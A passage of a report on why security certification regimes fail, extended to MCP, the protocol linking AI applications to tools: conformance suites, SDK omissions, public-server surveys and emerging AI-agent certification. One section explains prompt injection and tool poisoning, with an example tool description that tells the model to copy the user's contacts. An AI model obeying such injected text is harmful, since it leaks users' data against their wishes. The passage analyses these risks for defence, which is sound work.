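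There is some direct evidence that laboratories competed on leniency. Murdoch and colleagues write that laboratories with high standards complain that those standards have lost them business. Anderson and Fuloria describe a dispute in the late 1990s over digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. Britain and Germany objected that the French proposals were insecure. The French wrote a Protection Profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government could then object only by casting doubt on a laboratory it had licensed, and it gave way.

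These are anecdotes from critics of the system, and a laboratory that loses a customer has a motive to blame its own high standards. The Gujarat trial is stronger evidence because the same auditors reported more honestly under different incentives. However, it tested pollution auditors and changed several things at once.

Recent complaints about SOC 2 reports also fit the argument. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on how well a service company, such as a cloud provider, protects its customers' data. Software vendors now promise these reports within weeks or even hours and refer clients to accounting firms that will sign them. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, accountants complain of intense pressure on fees, and one describes reports that are identical except for the client's logo. The accountants who complain aren't neutral,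 because they compete with those accounting firms.

A more serious accusation is still unproven. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an anonymous whistleblower accused the start-up Delve of fabricating evidence and sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. Delve denies this and says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions.

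The premise about losses is clearest in banking. After British banks introduced chip cards, they often told customers who disputed a payment that they must have been careless or complicit, because the thief had used the right PIN. The banks cited certification as evidence, frequently without disclosing the reports, so customers couldn't have an expert check them. Anderson and Fuloria argue that the banks had less reason to prevent fraud once somebody else bore the losses, and point out that British card fraud rose by half in three years. The growth of online shopping could also explain much of that rise.

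#### Fixing one problem can worsen the other

Incentives matter most where the assessor has discretion. A laboratory can't easily be lenient about whether a device accepts a particular cipher suite, but it has much more freedom in how thoroughly it searches for unknown vulnerabilities, because a quick search and a long one can both satisfy the rules.

The American Common Criteria scheme responded by prescribing exact tests. A policymaker told Ferreira and colleagues that reviewing source code was expensive and risky for vendors, and that the results didn't inspire confidence because "we had no sense of consistency". Fixed tests leave less room for leniency, but they also make the assessment more like a finite list, which an attacker can exploit. A scheme that gives evaluators more freedom needs some other way to make them use it well.

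### Who applies for the certificate

Even an honest assessor can produce a misleading certificate if the wrong vendors apply. A vendor with a bad product may gain more from looking safe than a vendor with an established reputation. If the certificate is also cheap and easy to get, bad products will be overrepresented among the applicants, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Edelman uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out when a seal should reassure a buyer. The condition is that sound products get the seal more often than flawed ones:

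P(seal | sound) > P(seal | flawed)

The probability that a sound or flawed product is certified is the probability that its vendor applies, multiplied by the probability that the product then passes. Even if sound products are more likely to pass, flawed products may therefore be certified at a higher rate if their vendors are much more likely to apply.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of products have a serious flaw, and that an assessment rejects 40% of flawed products and 5% of sound ones. If the applicants are typical of the market, 18% of them are flawed and pass (0.30 × 0.60), and 66.5% are sound and pass (0.70 × 0.95). About 21% of certified products are therefore flawed (0.18 / 0.845). This is below the market average of 30%, so the certificate is informative.

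Now suppose that half the applicants have flawed products. The same calculation gives 0.30 / 0.775, or about 39%, which is worse than the market average. In a market of 1,000 products with 400 applicants, the results would be:

| | Typical applicants | Half of applicants flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 120 flawed, 280 sound | 200 flawed, 200 sound |
| Certified | 72 flawed, 266 sound | 120 flawed, 190 sound |
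| Flawed share of certified products | 21% | 39% |
| Flawed share of uncertified products | 34% | 26% |

The same test helps buyers in one market and misleads them in the other. With these rejection rates, once more than about 40% of applicants are flawed, a certified product is more likely to be flawed than the other products on sale, which is the comparison buyers usually make. This happens even though the assessor is no less accurate, and a certified product is still less likely to be flawed than a typical applicant.

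The example leaves out repairs. If every rejected vendor in the second market fixed its product and then passed, all 400 applicants would be certified and 120 of them (30%) would still be flawed, compared with 100 of the 600 other products (17%). The assessment would have removed 80 serious flaws, but buyers would still be safer choosing an uncertified product.

The TRUSTe seal fits this model because it went disproportionately to untrustworthy sites. Edelman (2006) also points out that an issuer gets a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection, which gives it little reason to screen out bad applicants.

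Buyers should eventually learn to ignore a seal like this, though Edelman suggests that many learn slowly, and some may never learn. If a scheme's first members are reputable, dubious firms can later profit from the good name those members created. Many companies want a SOC 2 report mainly because a contract requires one, which keeps up demand whether or not anybody believes the reports.

Adverse selection is a much weaker explanation where certification is compulsory. Careful and careless payment processors alike must be assessed against PCI DSS, so the model does little to explain why Heartland passed. It applies best to voluntary seals that are cheap and lightly checked.

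### Work moves to what the assessor scores

Vendors have limited time and money for security, so if a certificate affects sales and other security work doesn't, they will favour the work that earns the certificate. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. The number of passed tests might have been a fair guide to security before anybody was rewarded for passing, because careful developers would tend to pass more of them, but it is a worse guide once developers prepare for those particular tests.

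The easiest way to improve a score is often to change what is measured. Microsoft got Windows NT evaluated as a workstation without disks, a configuration that Anderson and Fuloria consider almost useless for most purposes. Patel describes consultants who look for the smallest claim that a laboratory can evaluate. The PIN-entry devices may be another example, because their designers protected the banks' keys much better than the customers' PINs.

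It is harder to show that certification takes effort away from other security work, because nobody knows what these vendors would have done without it. Some of the extra work is clearly useful. Interviewees in Ferreira and colleagues' study said that vendors had expanded their test suites and fixed many bugs during certification, and that Linux's random number generator had benefited greatly from the testing and review. A vendor that would otherwise have done very little may end up with a safer product even by working only on what the laboratory checks.

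The damage also depends on how closely the score matches the result people want. The Gujarat audits measured pollution itself, whereas security schemes mostly score features and procedures. In *Security Engineering*, Anderson defines assurance as an estimate of the likelihood that a system will not fail in a particular way, and would base that estimate partly on failure rates, breach reports and insurance claims. A vendor would find it harder to improve these figures without improving security, though it could still try to hide its breaches.

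### Remedies and where they have worked

#### Accreditation and inspection

Authorities license laboratories and can withdraw a licence for poor work, which in principle stops laboratories from competing on leniency. But as of 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case in which an authority had withdrawn a licence, even though researchers kept finding flaws in certified products. If laboratories don't expect to lose their licences, the threat does little to deter leniency.

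Accountants have gone further in checking one another's work. In May 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) advised the accountants who review other firms to look beyond a single SOC 2 report. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says that a reviewer who suspects a problem may compare about five reports from different partners, looking for identical risk assessments and tests. The institute also has experts recheck some of the reviewers' conclusions. It says this has improved the work of both firms and reviewers since the mid-2010s, but gives no figures.

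Financial auditing offers slightly better evidence. Journal of Accountancy reports that the US audit regulator's 2025 inspections found significantly fewer audit opinions based on too little evidence than its 2024 inspections did. Regular inspection may explain the drop, but the regulator may also have inspected a different mix of audits.

#### Government review

Reviewers at NIST and the national Common Criteria schemes can catch missing tests and contradictions in a laboratory's report, but they have trouble judging whether the report is true if it is all they see. An official who oversees Common Criteria laboratories told Ferreira and colleagues that a vendor's good and bad arguments look the same without the design evidence behind them.

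Aviation is the most encouraging example. According to one interviewee, evaluators get involved early in a project and make about three site visits a year on average. They can refuse a certificate if the manufacturer withholds evidence. Evaluators from different countries also meet every year to agree on how to apply the standard, and interviewees thought their judgements were fairly consistent.

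Consistent judgements can still be wrong. Ferreira and colleagues quote one expert who calls belief in the effectiveness of DO-178C and similar standards "superstition, not science or engineering". Aircraft software also takes years to develop and mainly has to survive faults and accidents, so the approach may not suit a product that changes weekly and has to resist attackers.

#### Reputation and repeat business

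An assessor that expects to be in business for decades should want to protect its reputation, but this incentive works only if buyers can connect a failure with the assessor. The British banks' trade association kept secret which laboratory had evaluated the PIN-entry devices, so the laboratory's reputation couldn't suffer. Reputation should work better for SOC 2, where a business partner can read the report and reject it if it looks like a template.

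Repeat business can help or harm, depending on the customer. A vendor that returns every few years will tend to favour a laboratory that gave it little trouble, while a large buyer that buys equipment every year has the opposite interest. Anderson and Fuloria cite the oil company Shell, which agreed to push for one company's security certification in its purchasing requirements for industrial control systems. They thought this promising but had no results to report yet.

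#### Liability and insurance

Liability has the longest history. Steam boilers began exploding more often after about 1800, and insurers helped devise certification procedures for them. In 1894, William Merrill founded UL, which tested products such as fire doors for the insurance industry. An insurer pays when a certified product fails, so it has good reason to want strict tests. Anderson and Fuloria don't give accident figures, but UL's growth to more than 1,000 standards suggests that insurers and manufacturers found its work useful. However, UL also produced the lock standard that omitted bumping, so better incentives don't guarantee a complete list of tests.

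Anderson and Fuloria expect liability to work for industrial control systems too, because the companies that buy them lose money if a saboteur stops production. These companies also have the expertise to question a certificate. But liability can backfire if it falls on the wrong party. European law presumed that signatures from certified electronic devices were valid, so hardly anyone bought a device, because buyers risked unlimited liability for signatures they hadn't made.

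It is harder for a cyber insurer to check a network than for a boiler insurer to check a boiler. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models insurers that offer cheaper cover to firms with good security and may audit a firm after it makes a claim. A larger discount gives the firm more reason to exaggerate its security, so the insurer may need to audit more often, which is uneconomical. An insurer also has a direct interest only in the losses its policies cover. If a breach mainly harms the firm's customers and they can't claim compensation, the insurer has little reason to pay for a stricter assessment.

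## Measurements of AI agent protocols: passing the tests and being secure

Researchers have begun to measure the gap between conformance and security in MCP, the protocol that connects AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. Developers now download its best-supported libraries nearly half a billion times a month, according to the July 2026 release post from Model Context Protocol (2026). (The maintainers publish under the protocol's own name.)

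### How an AI application uses a tool

In MCP's terms, the AI application is the host. It might be a chatbot or a coding assistant. For each outside service, the host runs a client, a small connector that exchanges messages with one server. The server is the program that provides the service, such as a company calendar. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to book a meeting:

1. The client asks the calendar server which tools it offers.
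2. The server returns a list. Each tool has a name, such as "create event", a description in ordinary language, and a definition of the inputs it accepts.
3. The host passes the list to the model, which reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The client sends this tool call to the server.
5. The server creates the event and returns a result, which the host may add to the text the model reads next.

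The model therefore reads text from the server in steps 2 and 5, and may act on it.

Most developers don't write these messages themselves. They use a software development kit (SDK), which here means a library that implements MCP for a programming language. Official SDKs exist for ten languages, including Python and TypeScript. An error in an SDK can spread to every product built on it, as the flaw in Infineon's library did.

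### The conformance suite and the SDK tiers

Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* describes how MCP's official conformance suite runs its automated tests. To test a server, the suite connects to it as a client, sends requests and checks the replies. To test a client, it starts its own server and checks the messages the client sends.

The maintainers use the results to sort the official SDKs into three tiers. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets these conditions, among others:

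| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| Support for new protocol features | Before the new version comes out | Within six months | No commitment |
| Fixes for critical bugs, including serious security flaws | Within seven days | Within two weeks | No requirement |

The percentages leave out tests that the maintainers have marked as pending, tests of experimental features, and disputed tests that the maintainers haven't yet ruled on. They usually leave out tests of older versions as well. These exclusions are mostly sensible, since an SDK shouldn't lose marks because a test contradicts the specification. But a developer can't tell from a score of 100% how much of the specification the remaining tests cover.

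An SDK's maintainers assess their own work and post the evidence, and a working group makes the final decision on its tier. This is closer to a PCI DSS self-assessment than to a laboratory evaluation, although the tests are public and anyone can rerun them. If a Tier 1 SDK fails any test for four weeks in a row, the group may move it to a lower tier.

The tiers probably give maintainers a useful target. In March 2026, the Ruby SDK was in Tier 3 and passed 83.3% of the server tests, according to Model Context Protocol. It has since reached Tier 1 with a score of 100% (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

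Developers of unofficial software can also use the suite. mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage* lists passes in all 30 server scenarios for one such implementation, but no client tests. Carleton (2026), an Anthropic engineer who leads the testing work, introduced a hosted version in September for clients and servers already in use. In the description of another talk, Carleton says the suite also strengthens security by simulating attacks. Such tests are useful, but they cover only the attacks someone has thought to include.

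A newer credential, the MCPA, certifies people instead of software. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) launched it in September 2026 to test whether developers understand MCP's architecture, security and implementation. Holding the credential doesn't make a developer's server conformant or secure.

### What changed in July 2026

The current version of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, changed the protocol and the rules for testing it. Under the previous version, a client and server began with a handshake and then usually kept a session open. Now each request contains the information the server needs to answer it, so a company can spread requests over many copies of a server.

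The new version also tightened the rules for logging in. MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program to act for them at another service without sharing their password. An authorization server checks the user and issues a token that works as a temporary pass. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client must now keep the credentials from each authorization server separate. If an authorization server identifies itself in its reply, the client must also check that it is the expected one. But the specification only recommends that authorization servers identify themselves, so a client may have nothing to check.

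A server may now ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from the client, a rule that was previously a recommendation. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every such question will therefore trace back to something the user or the AI agent started.

The change to testing may matter more in the long run. A proposal that alters the protocol's observable behaviour can no longer become final until the suite contains a matching test. The proposal's sponsor must list every requirement and recommendation in it, and link each one to a test or explain why there is none. Unlike a percentage score, this list shows which requirements and recommendations are untested.

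Model Context Protocol openly states the rule's limits. The rule doesn't apply to proposals that were already final. A program that ignores a recommendation gets a warning, not a failure. The rule also doesn't demand security tests beyond those the requirements call for.

### Violations that the suite misses

*MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the official Python and TypeScript SDKs, which had both passed all 42 applicable checks in the official test suite. It confirmed 13 places where the Python SDK failed to enforce the specification and 19 where the TypeScript SDK failed to do so. Seven of these appeared in both SDKs, leaving 25 distinct omissions. A second, independent suite graded the SDKs 96 and 94 and also missed all 25.

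The specification has a machine-readable part, which lists each message field and its permitted values, and a part in ordinary English. For the machine-readable part, the researchers' program compared each limit with the SDK's validation code. Where a check seemed to be missing, the program gave the SDK an invalid value to see whether the SDK accepted it. These tests confirmed 27 of 44 suspected problems.

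For the English part, a language model read the relevant code and voted three times on whether the code left out a required check. The researchers' system then examined the surrounding code and ran tests where it could. Only 5 of the 39 suspected problems remained after this step, so the model's votes alone would have been unreliable. The SDKs' developers reproduced and confirmed the reported findings.

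#### A number between 0 and 1

One of the Python findings concerns a feature called sampling, in which a server requests a response from the host's model. The server can attach a "cost priority", which indicates how much price should count when the host chooses a model. The specification limits this value to numbers from 0 to 1. The Python SDK checks that the value is a number but not that it is within this range, and it accepted 1001.

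The effect depends on what the application does with the number. Suppose a host gives each model a score by multiplying its cheapness by the cost priority and then adding its ability:

| Model | Cheapness | Ability | Score at cost priority 1 | Score at cost priority 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 600.9 |
| Large | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 201.1 |

The host chooses the large model at every permitted value but the small one at 1001. A server could therefore force a choice that the host's designer thought impossible. The user would get a worse answer, but this is a minor harm and hardly a security breach.

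A reader might dispute the word "violation" in this example, because the server broke the rule by sending 1001 and the SDK was only lenient in accepting it. Many programs deliberately accept slightly faulty messages so that they can work with software that doesn't follow the rules exactly. Sun and colleagues count any limit that an SDK fails to enforce as a gap. That is reasonable for a library whose users expect it to check messages for them, but it's a stricter standard than some developers would apply.

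#### How serious are the findings?

Most of the findings look minor. Of the 27 about fields, 19 concern missing checks on the format of web addresses and similar identifiers. One finding in the TypeScript SDK concerns a mandatory rule about authorisation, and it could easily matter more than all 19. Outsiders can't judge whether it does, because Sun and colleagues are withholding the details until the developers have fixed the problems.

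The researchers also tested 32 public servers built in TypeScript, run by companies such as Adobe, Google and Microsoft. All 32 accepted two malformed addresses in the information that a client gives about itself, which confirms that omissions in an SDK reach real products. But accepting those addresses doesn't make a server less secure if it never uses them. A server does have to use the identifier in a request for data. When the researchers sent a malformed one, 15 of the 21 servers that handled such requests rejected it.

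#### Why the suite missed them, and whether it could do better

The official suite mostly sends valid messages and checks that the program answers correctly. A missing input check only shows up when somebody sends an invalid value. Patel says Common Criteria laboratories, by contrast, spend most of their hours on bad input.

Better tests could close most of this gap. The limits on values are already machine-readable, so a program can generate a message that breaks each one. Sun and colleagues' system produced a runnable test for each of its 27 findings about fields. However, the July rule won't lead to such tests by itself, because most of the limits are older than the rule.

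Some tests would also have to run inside the SDK. If a server returns a tool list containing a malformed address, the client doesn't have to reply, so a test suite that only monitors messages can't determine whether the client detected the error.

The 13 and 19 findings are probably undercounts, because the system could find relevant code for only about 70% of the rules in English. The findings come from SDK versions for the November 2025 specification. The maintainers have since released new versions and deprecated sampling, the feature with the faulty number, though it will keep working for at least a year.

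### Rules that an SDK can leave out

The specification grades its rules with words that are standard in internet protocols. "MUST" marks an absolute requirement, "SHOULD" a recommendation that a developer may ignore for a good reason, and "MAY" a free choice. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, counted 275 clauses in the version from June 2025:

| Type of clause | Number | Share |
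|---|---|---|
| MUST, in all circumstances | 59 | 21.5% |
| MUST, under certain conditions | 78 | 28.4% |
| SHOULD, MAY and similar | 138 | 50.2% |

Yang and colleagues call the last two groups optional, which makes 78.5% of the specification optional. This overstates developers' freedom, because a rule that binds every server reachable over the web isn't optional for a company that runs one. On a stricter reading, about half of the clauses are optional.

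The researchers then used a conventional program to pick out the relevant code and a language model to check whether each of the ten official SDKs implemented each clause. For each SDK, human experts reviewed 20 of the clauses that the model judged missing.

| SDK | Judged missing, out of 275 | Unconditional requirements missing, out of 59 | Other clauses missing, out of 216 | Correct in the sample of 20 |
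|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 80 | 18 | 62 | 18 |
| TypeScript | 82 | 20 | 62 | 15 |
| Python | 93 | 17 | 76 | 13 |
| C# | 98 | 22 | 76 | 17 |
| Java | 106 | 24 | 82 | 18 |
| Rust | 116 | 26 | 90 | 18 |
| Kotlin | 147 | 36 | 111 | 18 |
| Ruby | 167 | 35 | 132 | 18 |
| Swift | 170 | 35 | 135 | 20 |
| PHP | 211 | 42 | 169 | 17 |

(The PHP figures are doubtful, because the paper's text gives a total of 202.)

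The tool was right about 86% of the time on average, but only 65% for Python. If the sample is typical, about 60 of Python's 93 reported omissions are real. The tool also overlooked omissions in Swift, where 6 of 20 clauses that it judged present were missing.

Even with these errors, the conformance suite appears to cover a small part of the specification. The Ruby SDK passed 83.3% of the server tests in March 2026, while Yang and colleagues' tool flagged 61% of all clauses as missing from the SDK. The figures may refer to different versions of the SDK, and the second includes rules for clients, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy.

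#### Is optional wording to blame?

Yang and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit the rules developers skip. Their data doesn't support their other claim, that developers mostly follow the mandatory rules and skip the optional ones. Across the ten SDKs, the tool marked about 47% of the unconditional requirements as missing, and about 46% of the other clauses. Most of the omissions are optional clauses only because the paper's definition makes most clauses optional. Making more rules mandatory may therefore achieve little unless somebody also tests them.

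The claim about attackers needs caution too. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each omission would let an attacker control the content or timing of a message, and it flagged 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as exploitable. Nearly every rule in a messaging protocol is about what to send or when, so almost any omission would meet this criterion. For example, the model flagged the lack of a setting for how often programs check that a connection is alive. The maintainers gave that report a low priority, and the July revision removed those checks from the protocol.

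The maintainers acknowledged 20 of the 26 omissions that the researchers reported. However, the researchers posted 17 of those 20 reports on public forums and deliberately left out any attack, so the maintainers confirmed that something was missing but not that an attacker could use it.

A few of the omissions were clearly important. The specification forbids clients from sending a server any token issued by another service's authorization server. The Python SDK checked only that it had an unexpired token, so it could send one service's token to another. The maintainers gave the report of this flaw their highest priority. Because the rule is a prohibition and not optional, this is another violation that testing should have caught.

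#### A notification that an attacker can simply not send

Yang and colleagues' main example involves a recommendation that servers notify the client when their list of tools changes, if they have said they will announce such changes. The Python SDK had a function for sending this notice but didn't call it when a server added a tool. The researchers point out that a malicious server could then change a tool's description without the client noticing.

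But the server's owner controls its software, so even if the SDK sent the notice automatically, a malicious owner could remove that code. The notice helps honest owners keep clients up to date but does little to stop malicious ones. A client would be better protected if it compared each new description with the one its user had approved.

Better tests can close part of this gap by checking conditional requirements whenever the condition applies and warning when a recommendation is neglected. But testing can't determine which recommendations should be requirements. Yang and colleagues suggest that the protocol's designers promote a small set of clauses with a large effect on security to requirements, much as they did in July with the rule about questions to users.

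### Valid messages with harmful content

A message can follow every rule in the specification and still harm the user, because the specification governs the form of a tool description while the model responds to its meaning. Prompt injection is text in data or tool descriptions that a model wrongly treats as instructions. When the text is in a tool's description, researchers call it tool poisoning.

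Suppose the description of the calendar's "create event" tool also includes an instruction to copy the user's contacts into the event. The model might follow it, because it normally relies on the description for how to use a tool. The server has sent valid text in the right field, the client has passed it on correctly, and the resulting tool call is valid too.

The server doesn't have to be malicious. A stranger could send the user a meeting invitation that contains similar instructions. A calendar server that works correctly would return the invitation as written, and the model might then follow the instructions.

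No rule about format can separate harmful tool descriptions from useful ones. One description might tell the model to check the user's time zone before booking a meeting, and another might tell it to check the user's email. Both are instructions, and the second could be appropriate in a tool that looks for travel plans. A test would have to judge whether the user wants the model to follow the instruction, which depends on the user and the task.

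#### Counting servers and counting successes

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) looked for these problems on public servers. An automated scanner flagged tool poisoning on 47 of 414 servers (11%) and prompt injection on 22 (5%). Padilla advises treating such counts as estimates. The tests for tool poisoning included a search for suspicious phrases, which can flag innocent text.

They also don't measure how often attacks succeed. Padilla tested servers and left out attacks in which a document misleads the host's model. Whether a model obeys an injected instruction depends on the model and the host's safeguards, so the same server might be dangerous with one application and harmless with another. Measuring success rates requires experiments on complete agents. Sun and colleagues cite one such benchmark, MCPTox, which uses poisoned tool descriptions based on real servers. A rate measured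 on one model may not hold for its successor.

Rates like this are hard to turn into a pass or a fail. If a model ignores 99% of injected instructions, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker would do better by repeating whatever worked.

Better conformance tests can't close this gap, because there is no violation to find. They could in principle check some defences around the model, such as whether the host asks the user before running a risky tool. But the official suite's rules treat what a client displays to its user as unobservable, and allow proposals to leave such requirements untested. The host's designer can also limit the damage by restricting what the assistant can access. For example, an assistant without access to the user's contacts can't leak them, whatever instructions a tool description contains.

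### Servers on the open internet

Even a perfect SDK leaves many decisions to the person who sets up a server, including which tools to offer and who may use them. Padilla's survey is the best evidence here of how people make those decisions.

Padilla searched eleven sources, such as package registries and internet-wide scans, and contacted the candidate servers in four rounds between 15 and 24 July 2026. Of these, 640 were confirmed as MCP servers, and 414 went through the full set of tests. The sample was not random, and it covered only a small part of the population, since another scan in May had found more than 21,000 apparent MCP servers. The survey also left out servers that run on a user's own computer, which may be the majority.

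#### Missing logins

Padilla found that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) didn't use OAuth, but this figure is misleading as a measure of how many servers are open to strangers. Some of the 380 used other credentials, such as a fixed key. More importantly, Padilla excluded servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error, and tested only servers that anyone could reach without credentials, so the sample can have included few of the best-protected servers.

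A less prominent but more useful figure is that 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) in the third round let anyone use their tools without a credential. The same exclusions may have inflated this figure too. Some of these servers may also be open on purpose, since a server that searches public documentation doesn't need a login. Padilla does cite a larger study of 7,973 servers, which also found that most lacked OAuth.

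The specification makes authorisation optional, so a server without a login can fully conform to it. The official test suite could correctly pass such a server.

#### Dangerous tools and ordinary bugs

More worryingly, Padilla counted 687 tools, across the 640 servers, that appeared to run operating-system commands for anyone who connected. One server can offer many such tools, so the number of servers offering them is smaller. In the third round, 41 of 464 servers (9%) received the survey's "critical" rating, which Padilla mostly associates with tools of this kind. Some may run in isolated environments where a command can't do much harm, but if even half of them don't, strangers can take control of a substantial number of machines.

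The survey also led to 68 reports of specific vulnerabilities, 19 of them public when Padilla wrote. Several are types of flaw long known in other software. One server was open to SQL injection, the method that let intruders into Heartland. Another could fetch any web address, including internal addresses of the cloud service it ran on. Padilla inferred this from a delay of 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds normally, which suggests that the server tried to reach the internal address but doesn't prove that an attacker could have obtained anything valuable there.

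One person did the whole survey, including the manual checks before each report. Padilla acknowledges the risk of bias and has published the scanner so that others can repeat the work.

#### What could testing do for deployed servers?

Carleton's hosted conformance tests should help operators find protocol errors in the servers they run, whereas the SDK tiers depend on tests of example programs. The hosted tests wouldn't flag a command tool that works as designed, or a database flaw behind a valid tool call. A scanner like Padilla's can find some of these problems, but it is a security test and has the same limits as the scanners that Rahaman and colleagues tried on their flawed shop.

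Any test result for a deployed server may also go out of date within days. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third round, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared three days later. Padilla attributes this mainly to developers who put up temporary servers while experimenting. Unstable measurements may explain part of it, because the number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464 and then fell to 296 within a week, while the number of candidates grew steadily, by 18% in all. Servers with a critical rating were less likely to disappear (9 of 41, compared with 184 of the other 423).

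## Would certifying AI interfaces repeat the gap?

The argument that certifying AI interfaces would repeat the gap is an analogy. FIPS 140, Common Criteria and PCI DSS certified that a product or firm met a list of requirements, but attackers still got in, and a certificate for an AI interface would also rest on a list. The analogy holds only as far as the causes of the earlier failures also apply to AI interfaces. Failures whose causes are absent shouldn't recur, but the older record will understate the problem if AI systems add causes of their own.

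The answer also depends on what the certificate covers. An AI interface connects ordinary software, such as an MCP client and an MCP server, to a model that reads the data passing through and acts on it. The comparison is fairly favorable for the software but unfavorable for the model.

### Who certifies AI agents now

NIST, which runs FIPS 140, has so far announced guidelines for AI agents but no certificate. It began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to the launch notice, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative aims to help industry write standards for agents, support open protocols, and research agents' security and identity. The guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST also develops security evaluations, which are meant to inform protocol developers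 and help consumers compare products.

Much of the work since then has been preparatory. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued a series of NIST blog posts on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and the defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. It is meant to give the writers of later standards a common vocabulary, so testable requirements are probably still some way off. (The draft uses "super intelligence" where older documents have "AI". The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) explains that an executive order changed the term across federal agencies.)

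Voluntary guidelines may not stay voluntary in practice. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what buyers and regulators demand. It expects testing and assurance to be one focus of the initiative.

Private certification has moved faster. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents, according to KPMG, which holds a certificate for one of its own AI capabilities. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers security, safety and reliability. The auditing firm Sensiba says the standard is updated every quarter to reflect new research, new AI capabilities and real incidents. Vendors already advertise their certification. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, which sells software to finance departments, announced that it was the first platform of its kind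 to get the certificate.

*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a joint offering from AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the body behind SOC 2. The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and includes quarterly retesting of agents, according to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). The institute is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January, Journal of Accountancy reports.

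The company that wants an AIUC-1 certificate appears to hire and pay the auditor, as it does for SOC 2. More generally, the Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that claims about AI safety rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors that the companies select. Some of the assessors also work under older standards. Schellman, the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, for example, sells PCI assessments and SOC reports.

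AIUC-1 has a safeguard that SOC 2 lacks. According to *AIUC-1* (2026), an unofficial summary on ai-era.pages.dev, the auditor doesn't issue the certificate, so someone else should see the evidence before a company is certified. But the summary lists ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, as both a certified company and a technical contributor to the standard. Lock makers had a similar role in the standards that omitted bumping.

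The insurance business could be a more valuable safeguard, as it was for Underwriters Laboratories. This works only if AIUC, or an insurer with influence over the standard, carries a substantial share of the risk. If AIUC mainly earns fees for certificates and arranges insurance that others provide, its incentives are closer to TRUSTe's.

Demand for assessors is likely to grow. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House in September 2026. Desai, who runs Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments or what independence means, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but the Gujarat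 auditors are good evidence that formal independence isn't enough.

### Six causes compared

The table compares the main causes of the gap in the older regimes with the situation in AI. "Protocol software" means clients, servers and SDKs.

| Cause of the gap | Example from the older regimes | Protocol software | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow boundary | USB drives that a program outside the module unlocked | Similar | Worse |
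| Weak specification | Fixed keys that the X9.31 rules allowed | Similar, but quicker to repair | Worse |
| Frozen version | YubiKeys awaiting recertification | Better | Worse |
| Shallow adversarial testing | PIN-entry devices open to a paperclip | Similar | Mixed |
| Assessor incentives | Scanning companies that certified a flawed shop | Better | Similar |
| One-word verdict | Windows 2000 at EAL4 | Similar | Worse |

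An MCP conformance test covers only the messages. It leaves out the model, the server owner's choice of tools and whatever the host shows its user. Such exclusions are normal, and the certifiers of the USB drives could have fixed theirs simply by extending the boundary to include one small program. Extending it to include a model would be harder, because nobody knows how to write complete requirements for one.

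MCP's specification has gaps like those DUHK exploited. A server can conform without any login, just as a module could conform with the same key in every unit. But MCP's maintainers can fix a weak rule quickly once somebody points it out, although the fix still has to reach every product. They published one version of the specification in November 2025 and tightened the login rules in the next, eight months later. NIST, by contrast, took about 18 years to drop the X9.31 generator after cryptographers described the problem.

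Speed helps even more with the problem of frozen versions. Because MCP's tests are automatic and public, a developer can fix a flaw, rerun the tests and publish the new result without waiting for a laboratory, so developers rarely have to choose between patching and staying certified.

Models are harder to hold to a fixed version. Patel points out that an online service has no evaluated configuration for a customer to reproduce, because the provider runs the only copy and keeps changing it. An agent's vendor may also replace the underlying model without renaming the product. New models come out much more often than any scheduled assessment. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, lists five model reports dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. An agent that passed a quarterly test on 9 November could have run on a different model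 for nearly three months before its next test.

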